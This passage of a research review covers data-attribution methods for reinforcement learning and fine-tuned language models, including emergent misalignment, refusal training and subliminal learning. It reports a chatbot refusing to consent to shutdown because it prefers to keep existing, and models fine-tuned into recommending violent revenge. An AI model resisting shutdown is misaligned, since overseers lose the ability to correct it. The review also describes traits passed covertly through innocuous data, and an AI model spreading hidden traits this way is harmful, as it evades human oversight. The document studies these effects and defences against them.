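Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each output, using new outputs from a model saved at step 100. By then, 82% to 93% of the outputs contained the word QZXBT, and outputs without it were unusual for the model. Each method's score was the probability that it ranked an output with the word above one without it from the same group, so guessing scores 0.5. Ranking outputs by their probability under the model did at least as well as the gradient methods. After a correction for output probability, gradient direction scored 0.49, 0.62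 and 0.63 on the three seeds, and gradient size scored 0.73, 0.52 and 0.74. On a fresh set of outputs from the same seed-1 model, the score for direction fell from 0.62 to 0.53.

This second test measures whether gradients can be used to detect the behaviour in new outputs. It is easier to interpret than to apply, because the model was never trained on those outputs. A search for the word QZXBT would also have found them all. The results cover one small model and one algorithm and do not rule out better attribution with exact metagradients.

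Gradients for the word QZXBT alone gave a more consistent result. On all three seeds, they had positive cosine similarities (0.23, 0.11 and 0.30) with a target gradient taken from places where the model itself had used the word. When the target came from an artificial reply that began with QZXBT, the similarities were −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11. The evidence for Yu and colleagues' planted facts was also in a few tokens.

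### When removal changes later data

An output that changes the model during training also changes what the model writes in the next round. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two ways to measure the effect of removing that output from the training data: a replay, which trains the changed model on the same later data as before, and an intervention, which lets the changed model collect new data.

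Rege's main quantity is the effect of an intervention on the final model. It keeps everything that happened up to and including the round in question, but reduces the weight of one observation in the model's update. The changed model then collects all its later data itself, and the result is an average over the data it might collect. For a small change in weight, this effect is the sum of two parts:

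average replay effect + Σ (change in probability of each possible future) × (final value in that future)

For example, suppose a model has a 60% chance of collecting dataset A next and a 40% chance of collecting dataset B. Its final score will be 0.9 after A or 0.5 after B, so its expected score is 0.74. Suppose also that removing one observation would raise the final score by 0.02 after either dataset, but lower the chance of collecting A to 50%. A replay that keeps the collected data fixed gives an effect of +0.02. If the model collects new data instead, its expected score is 0.72, so the true effect is −0.02.

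Rege proves that the sign can flip in this way even for a learner that makes only two choices between two options. The proof uses a large learning rate. When the learning rate is small and the learner keeps trying both options, the gap between the two effects shrinks with the square of the learning rate, and a replay is a good approximation.

Training records are generally not enough to calculate the effect of an intervention. Even if we knew the probability of every possible future and how the changed model would learn from each one, we would not know how the change affects those probabilities. We can calculate the effect if the learner influences future data only through its own choices and the probabilities of those choices are known. We then give each recorded future more or less weight depending on how likely the changed learner would have been to make the same choices. This also requires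 that the original learner could have made every choice open to the changed one, and that the records contain enough information to evaluate the final model.

A language model with a fixed list of prompts and a fixed checker roughly fits this description. In practice, the weights on the recorded texts could vary enormously. For example, if the changed model gives each of a text's 1,000 tokens a 1% higher probability, that text counts about 21,000 times as much. The condition fails if later prompts depend on the model in some unknown way.

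### Influence across training rounds

*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of removing one piece of experience from PPO training, including the effect on later rounds. The method is a form of unrolling with an added term for the change in the data that the model collects.

A training example's effect over several rounds can differ from its immediate effect. In a simulated moon landing, some actions that steadied the lander seemed harmful over one round but proved helpful over several. Single-round scores also tended to be too high for experience from late in an episode.

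Liu and colleagues tested their scores on two simulated robots. They retrained the model over two rounds, leaving out random subsets of the data, and let it collect new data between rounds.

| Method | LDS, Ant | LDS, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF without the data-collection term | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Full RL-IF | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Following later steps improved the predictions, but the term for new data made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues also prove that this term stays relatively small if the learning rate is low enough and falls over time. The experiment is weaker evidence that changes in the data hardly matter, because they have little time to build up in two rounds. Both versions also have an LDS of about 0.2, so they fail to predict most of the variation between subsets. Some of that variation could come from changes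 in the data that the full version estimates badly.

Their filtering method, RINSE, trains for up to five rounds, removes the experience with the most harmful scores, and repeats those rounds from the same starting point. The second pass replays the data from the first, so the simpler version of the score suits it. On six standard tasks, RINSE needed on average 43% less new experience than ordinary PPO to reach the same performance. On Ant, its best average reward was 1,643, compared with 734 for ordinary PPO and 862 for filtering by single-round scores. RINSE took slightly longer than ordinary PPO on two of the six tasks. When the researchers trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion weights, to write less toxic text, RINSE was more than three times as fast as ordinary training.

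These gains are consistent with Nautiyal's results, because a filter can improve training by removing generally unhelpful experience even if its scores cannot identify which outputs led the model to learn a particular behaviour.

### Filtering a language model's outputs

The single-round scores come from *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025), which introduced attribution for PPO. They are gradient similarities, so they do not measure effects on later rounds. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) adapted this idea to language models that learn to reason. They measure influence on the loss for worked solutions that people prefer. Before each update, they discard every output whose gradient would raise this loss and give more weight to those that would lower it most.

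Shu and colleagues tested the filter on five models with one to eight billion weights. On school arithmetic, Llama-3-8B answered correctly 68% of the time with the filter and 56% with ordinary PPO. Using the scores worked better than discarding a random half of the outputs, so the scores carried useful information. Some of that information came from the worked solutions, which ordinary PPO did not use during reinforcement learning, and performance fell when the filter had fewer of them.

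The filter discarded many outputs that had reached the right answer. These outputs had flawed reasoning, such as wrong intermediate steps or missing calculations, more often than the correct outputs it kept. The scores measured agreement with the worked solutions, but the reinforcement learning reward depended only on the final answer, so an output with a negative score could still have helped the model earn more reward.

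## Behaviour of fine-tuned language models

Researchers know where a model learned a fact or nonsense word that they planted in its training data, but they don't know which examples produced most of the behaviours that people want to explain. For example, any of thousands of documents could have contributed to a chatbot's flattery or reckless advice. Researchers first applied influence scores to such behaviours in large pretrained models, which were too expensive for them to retrain. Later studies used models fine-tuned on datasets small enough to make retraining possible.

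### Influence functions at 52 billion weights

Before 2023, no one had applied influence functions to models with more than 300 million weights. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, extended the method to language models with up to 52 billion weights. The main obstacle was the inverse Hessian, which they approximated with EK-FAC.

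EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. EK-FAC replaces this part with two matrices of a million entries each, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. These matrices determine a million directions in the layer's weights. EK-FAC estimates the curvature along each direction, adds the damping constant, and divides the gradient's component in that direction by the result.

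One query was a chatbot's reply when asked to consent to being shut down. The chatbot refused and wrote that it would prefer to continue existing and learning. For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential training sequences all shared short strings with the query, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. One was about bishops in colonial America. For the 52-billion-weight model, the top sequences shared few words with the query but had related themes. They included a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and a story about a man struggling to survive in a desert.

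Larger models showed the same shift towards abstract similarity in mathematics, programming and text in other languages. However, the scores remained sensitive to word order. A training sequence had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply.

A few sequences had much higher scores than the rest. The upper end of the distribution roughly followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of the score divided the number of sequences above it by about the same factor. Even so, the total influence was spread over many sequences, and Grosse and colleagues concluded that typical behaviours do not come from memorising a handful of texts.

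"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" did not check its scores by full retraining, because retraining a 52-billion-weight model for each deleted sequence would have taken far too much computation. It compared the scores with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) instead, and left open how well the PBRF describes training. According to the paper, the scores would probably miss changes such as the formation of a new circuit. The scores also described the pretrained model, although the chatbot that wrote the reply had been fine-tuned. The lists of influential sequences are easier to interpret for larger models, but nobody has shown that they better predict the effect of retraining without those sequences.

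### Poor detection in fine-tuned models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested the method on Llama 2 and Mistral models with seven billion weights each. They fine-tuned both with LoRA, a common technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In one experiment, they mixed 20 harmful requests and answers with harmless examples. The table shows how often the example with the highest score for a harmful answer was harmful. The influence columns give the range across three gradient-based methods.

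| Harmful share of the data | Llama 2, influence | Llama 2, representation similarity | Mistral, influence | Mistral, representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93–95% | 98% | 83–93% | 100% |
| 25% | 29–53% | 98% | 8–35% | 98% |
| 8% | 0–7% | 98% | 10–21% | 96% |

Random selection would match the first column, so on Llama 2 the influence methods did worse than chance when harmful examples were rare. Representation similarity almost always ranked a harmful example first but was much worse at finding all of them. When 8% of the data was harmful, only 51% of the 20 examples it ranked highest were harmful on Llama 2, and 16% on Mistral.

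These figures measure how well the scores detect harmful examples, which can differ from how much those examples influence the retrained model. But in this case the harmful examples as a group clearly caused the behaviour. Llama 2 complied with about 0.5% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data, and with 90% after fine-tuning on the mixed data. A ranking that puts harmless examples first is therefore hard to defend, even if deleting one harmful example out of 20 would change little.

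Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failures. The first two, errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and doubt about whether fine-tuning has converged, are also known from smaller networks. The third, which they consider the most fundamental, is that changing a model's weights does not necessarily change its behaviour.

The influence function multiplies the change in the weights by the target's gradient, so a change that does not affect the target gets a score of zero. But the target is usually the probability of one particular text, which is only a proxy for a behaviour. Suppose a model refuses every dangerous request, using each of two wordings half the time. If further training makes it use the first wording 90% of the time, the log-probability of that wording rises by 0.59, but the model refuses exactly as often as before. An influence score could predict this rise correctly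 without indicating whether the model refuses more often.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can make it behave badly in general, for example by giving harmful answers to questions about other subjects. Betley and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. It is a natural test for influence scores because the training dataset is small and the behaviour goes well beyond anything in it.

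Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, changed the target to address the problem of wording. They started from a direction v in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". The target function is then

f(θ) = v · a(x, θ)

where a(x, θ) is the activation on query x at one layer. The rest of the influence function stays the same. The advantage showed in a query where a fine-tuned model recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. The ordinary influence function pointed to training data about legal terms and tax relief. With the new target, the influential data concerned oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

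Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, on four datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and arithmetic with mistakes. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the trait on all four. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could produce a model more "evil" than one trained on all the data. For insecure code, training on the full dataset gave an evil score near 1 out of 100, while training on the selected examples gave a score about ten times as high.

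This is weaker evidence than it seems that a few examples drive the behaviour. Half of each dataset was harmless, so any method that merely separated the two halves would have selected a purely misaligned subset. Comparing the subset with the whole dataset therefore doesn't separate whether the method can identify bad examples from whether some bad examples matter more than others.

Kowal and colleagues also tried scores that are faster to compute. One projects a training response's activation onto v, without computing any gradients. On 1,000 examples it took 57 seconds, against about 1,160 for an influence function. It sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic mistakes, whose subject is far from the trait, but it did best on a real collection of conversations between people and assistants. Fine-tuning on all of that data raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67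 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that this method rated safest gave the same instruction score and an evil score of 0.8. The method roughly approximates their influence function, but it leaves out the inverse Hessian and uses the response's activation in place of the gradient of the training loss. Good filtering is therefore possible without calculating the inverse Hessian or that gradient.

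### Bad advice with unequal effects

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of harmless examples by using datasets of only bad advice. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice. They then asked it 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model judge the answers.

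The study's target was a loss like GRPO's, computed on ten sampled answers to each question with the judge's scores as rewards. With this loss, features that aligned and misaligned answers share, such as being in English, largely cancel out. The study computed influence functions with EK-FAC and repeated each retraining with 12 seeds.

| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All the bad advice | about 45% |
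| Without a random 20% | about 45% |
| Without the 20% with the highest influence | about 40% |
| Without the 20% with the lowest influence | almost 55% |
| Without the 20% that Wildguard rated least harmful | about 47% |

Removing the examples that Wildguard, a safety classifier, rated most harmful made no significant difference, so the influence scores contained information that the harmfulness ratings did not. The scores also distinguished among examples between the extremes. When the researchers trained models on separate tenths of the data, those trained on more influential tenths were generally more misaligned. The top tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points above that of a random tenth, and the bottom tenth produced a rate about 20 points below it.

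But the misalignment does not depend on a small set of examples. Training on a random 5% of the data produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. Even the least influential 5% produced a misalignment rate of about 20%, while the original model gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time. These examples cause misalignment by themselves, yet removing similar ones from the full dataset increases it. Both results are possible because an influence score compares an example with the rest of the data, not with having no data. For example, a model fitted to the numbers 1, 2 and 6 learns their mean, 3. Removing the 1 raises the fitted mean to 4, but a model that started at 0 and trained only on the 1 would rise to 1.

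Cosine similarity between gradients filtered almost as well as EK-FAC, so the experiment supports using gradients but provides little evidence about the Hessian. For a given model, the ranking was fairly stable across seeds, with rank correlations between 0.75 and 0.85, whereas those for blocks of arithmetic text were close to zero. Starting every fine-tuning run from the same pretrained weights may contribute to this stability.

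Paulo and colleagues found much more disagreement between models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families. On car advice, the correlations between their rankings were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and on career and educational advice some were negative. Filtering OLMo's data generally worked less well with another model's scores than with its own. Which examples cause misalignment therefore depends on the model as well as the dataset. This is consistent with the training objective, which also depends on both.

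To look for a property that a person could recognise in influential examples, the researchers also had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the vulnerability of the person asking. Influential examples were more likely to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but the correlations were only moderate, and selecting data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting it by influence. The top-ranked examples contain bad career advice, and the bottom-ranked ones look much the same.

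### Reweighting and rewriting

Filtering has worked less well on ordinary fine-tuning data. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) tried many attribution methods on broad behaviours of OLMo models, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue or telling users their feelings are valid. For most of these behaviours, removing the targeted examples and retraining had very little effect. One possible reason is that thousands of other examples encourage the same behaviour.

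Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, asked whether such failures come from choosing the wrong examples or from doing the wrong thing with them. They mainly targeted abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC on four language models with one to seven billion parameters to find the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples with the most positive influence on abstention and the 2.5% with the most negative. They then doubled the weight of these examples, deleted them, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers. They used the same data order each time they retrained a model.

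Doubling and deletion had unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and did not reliably do better than the same changes to random examples. Other weights produced no consistent pattern either. Rewriting the answers as abstentions made all four models abstain more often, and rewriting them as confident answers made them abstain less. These effects were larger and lasted longer than those of rewriting random examples.

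They repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B with refusals of harmful requests. The table gives safety scores on two benchmarks, where higher is safer. "Positive" and "negative" refer to the predicted influence on refusal. The unchanged model scored 0.79 on WildJailbreak and 0.84 on HarmBench.

| Change | WildJailbreak, positive | WildJailbreak, negative | WildJailbreak, random | HarmBench, positive | HarmBench, negative | HarmBench, random |
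|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight doubled | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Deleted | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

On HarmBench, doubling the weight of examples that should have strengthened refusal (positive examples) weakened it slightly, and doubling the weight of those that should have weakened it (negative examples) strengthened it slightly. Rewriting the examples' answers had a much clearer effect, but its advantage over rewriting random examples varied. On WildJailbreak, rewriting random answers to comply did nearly as much damage as rewriting the positive ones, and more than rewriting the negative ones. Rewriting the positive examples to refuse also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

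Luo and colleagues point out that rewriting does not test the original influence scores, which describe a change in an example's weight. The influence function can predict the effect of a rewrite, but this requires the gradient of the new answer as well:

(1/N) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ [∇ℓ(old answer, θ̂) − ∇ℓ(new answer, θ̂)]

In the three-number example, changing the 1 to a 10 replaces a gradient of 2 with one of −7. The formula predicts that the mean will rise by 3, from 3 to 6. This prediction is exact because changing a label in this model doesn't change the curvature. Removing the 1 would raise the mean by only 1.

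Rewriting may have a stronger effect because of the size of the gradients in the formula. A trained model usually fits its original answers well, so their gradients are small, but a new answer that contradicts the original has a large gradient. When the researchers recalculated the scores with the rewritten abstentions, the scores rose sharply, and examples that had a negative influence on abstention now had a positive one. The new scores therefore matched the direction of the rewriting effect.

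The original scores remain useful for finding relevant questions. Many of the examples ranked highest and lowest concerned questions without a reliable answer, which are natural places to teach a model to abstain. But a method can find these examples without correctly predicting the effect of changing their weights in training. Influence scores are defined to predict that effect, and in these experiments they failed to do so.

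### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model learns a trait from training data that has no visible sign of it. A teacher model is instructed to, for example, love cats, and then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything but numbers. A student model with the same original weights trains on the remaining lists, without the instruction, and becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

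In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning depends on the rank of the LoRA adapter, which limits how complex a change the added weights can make. One Qwen model originally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its replies about favourite animals. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of replies at rank 32, but in 22.0% at rank 256 and 1.0% at rank 2. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter. It also mostly disappeared when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed between training and testing. At rank 32, leaving out the default instructions during testing reduced the figure to 12.9%.

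Fine-tuning on the same number lists can therefore produce the trait or not, depending on which weights are updated. Any test that checks influence scores by retraining on such data would have to reproduce the fine-tuning set-up closely.

### Weak signals and shared weights

One explanation is that each example carries a very weak signal and the signals add up. Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, describe signals that cannot be observed in individual data points, and trace them to an approximately linear structure in the log-probabilities of language models. They apply this to existing preference data, where each prompt x has a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) gives their selection formula. For a hidden instruction s, each pair scores

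[log p(y⁺ | x, s) − log p(y⁻ | x, s)] − [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)]

The score is positive if the instruction would make a model favour the preferred reply more strongly. If the gap in log-probability between the two replies is 1.0 without the instruction and 1.2 with it, the pair scores 0.2. Training the student on the pairs with the highest length-adjusted scores gives it the trait that the instruction describes, although the instruction never appears in the data. This effect transfers between different models, unlike the effect with number lists.

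Suppose, as an invented example, that an attribution method measures each number list's influence on the trait at the student's starting weights. The scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.1 if the teacher had the trait, or 0 if it did not. The best guess from a single score about whether the teacher had the trait would be right 52% of the time, but if it did, the average over 10,000 lists would be ten standard errors above zero. The highest-scoring lists would look almost the same in both cases, since the top 1% would average about 2.8 with the trait and 2.7 without it. Yet if the effects were additive, deleting that 1% when the teacher had the trait would remove more than a quarter of the total influence.

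The average influence score is informative only before or during training. Without a regulariser, scores computed at a minimum of the training loss add up to zero, whatever the student model has learned. Finding a trait spread across the whole dataset therefore requires gradients from the starting weights or from the training run.

A second explanation concerns why irrelevant outputs carry the trait at all. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a vector d, and that some output is a · θ, a linear function of the weights. The teacher's output is then higher by a · d. One gradient step of size η towards the teacher's output, using half the squared error, moves the student by η(a · d)a. Its movement in the direction of d is proportional to

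η(a · d)²

which is never negative. Matching any output of the teacher, whatever its subject, therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, as long as the step is small and the two started from the same weights.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) analyse a small image classifier with one output for each of the ten digits and some extra outputs that have no task. The teacher learns to recognise digits. The student learns only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on random noise, yet it comes to recognise digits much better than chance. The two kinds of output share their earlier layers, so a change that helps with one also affects the other. The amount of transfer depends on a kernel, a table of dot products between the gradients of the digit outputs and those of the extra outputs. In the simplest case, where each model takes a single step, the predicted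 change never increases the loss on the digit task. More of the skill transfers when there are more extra outputs.

The derivation does not cover language models, but the dot products in its kernel are the same quantities that gradient similarity uses for attribution. A gradient-based score could therefore correctly measure how much each noise image taught the student, even though looking at the highest-scoring images would explain nothing.

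### Recovering the trait from averages

If the signal is weak but consistent, averaging should make it visible. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) average over whole datasets in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*. They use one teacher with an unknown trait to generate data for several unrelated tasks, then fine-tune a separate copy of the original model on each dataset. Each copy's weight change contains the trait, plus skills that vary from task to task.

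The plain average may still consist mostly of skills, because they involve larger changes. The method therefore divides the average change in each direction by the variance of that change across datasets. Suppose the trait's direction has a mean change of 1 and a variance of 0.01, while a skill's direction has a mean of 10 and a variance of 25. The skill dominates the plain average, but after the division the trait has a value of 100 and the skill 0.4. For animal preferences, the method recovered the trait without a description of it, and removing that direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill. The calculation always produces some direction, even when the teacher has no trait, so researchers still have to amplify it in a model and observe what changes.

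*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) contains the closest existing test of an influence-like quantity. Hadley and Gultepe gave teacher models an animal preference, either with an instruction or by adding a fixed direction, called a steering vector, to their activations. They then ran the original model on the teachers' number lists and averaged the gradients of the loss with respect to its activations. With steered teachers, the average gradient correlated with the steering vector for the right animal, clearly in Gemma 2B and more weakly in Llama 3.1 8B. With instructed teachers, they found no usable signal. They note that they would probably not have identified the animal without the correct directions to compare against.

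### Missed causes and unreadable ones

A list of influential examples can fail to explain a behaviour in two ways. The scores may miss the cause, in which case removing the top examples has no more effect than removing random ones. Or the scores may be correct, but a reader cannot see why those examples matter. Both failures produce a list that looks irrelevant, so only retraining can distinguish them. Luo and colleagues' deletions are an example of the first. The bad-advice rankings come close to the second, because they predicted the effects of filtering but nobody could fully explain what the top examples had in common.

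Nobody appears to have published the test that would settle the question for subliminal data. The test would score every number list for its influence on the trait, remove the highest-scoring lists, retrain the student, and compare it with students trained after lists were removed at random. Hadley and Gultepe's experiment averages over a dataset and does not rank or remove examples. They argue that even if someone traced the behaviour to the right data, it would remain unclear how the data and the behaviour are related.

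Scoring single tokens might narrow the search. According to Nief and colleagues, earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect depends on the tokens where the teacher's prediction differs from the student's, and that leaving these tokens out of the training loss eliminates it. The cause may thus be concentrated in a small share of the tokens, even though it is spread over many examples. But a reader who learned that 087 was the important token in a list would still have no reason to connect it with cats.

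It is also difficult to choose which answer to score. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how teachers with one preference changed a student's probabilities for 30 possible answers. In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. An investigator who scored the data only for emerald would miss the larger effect on green.

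A description of the whole dataset may be more useful here than a list of examples. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* presents SALVE, a method that searches for a written instruction that could explain the hidden effect. On preference data selected with Aden-Ali and colleagues' formula, SALVE recovered instructions that reflected the hidden trait.
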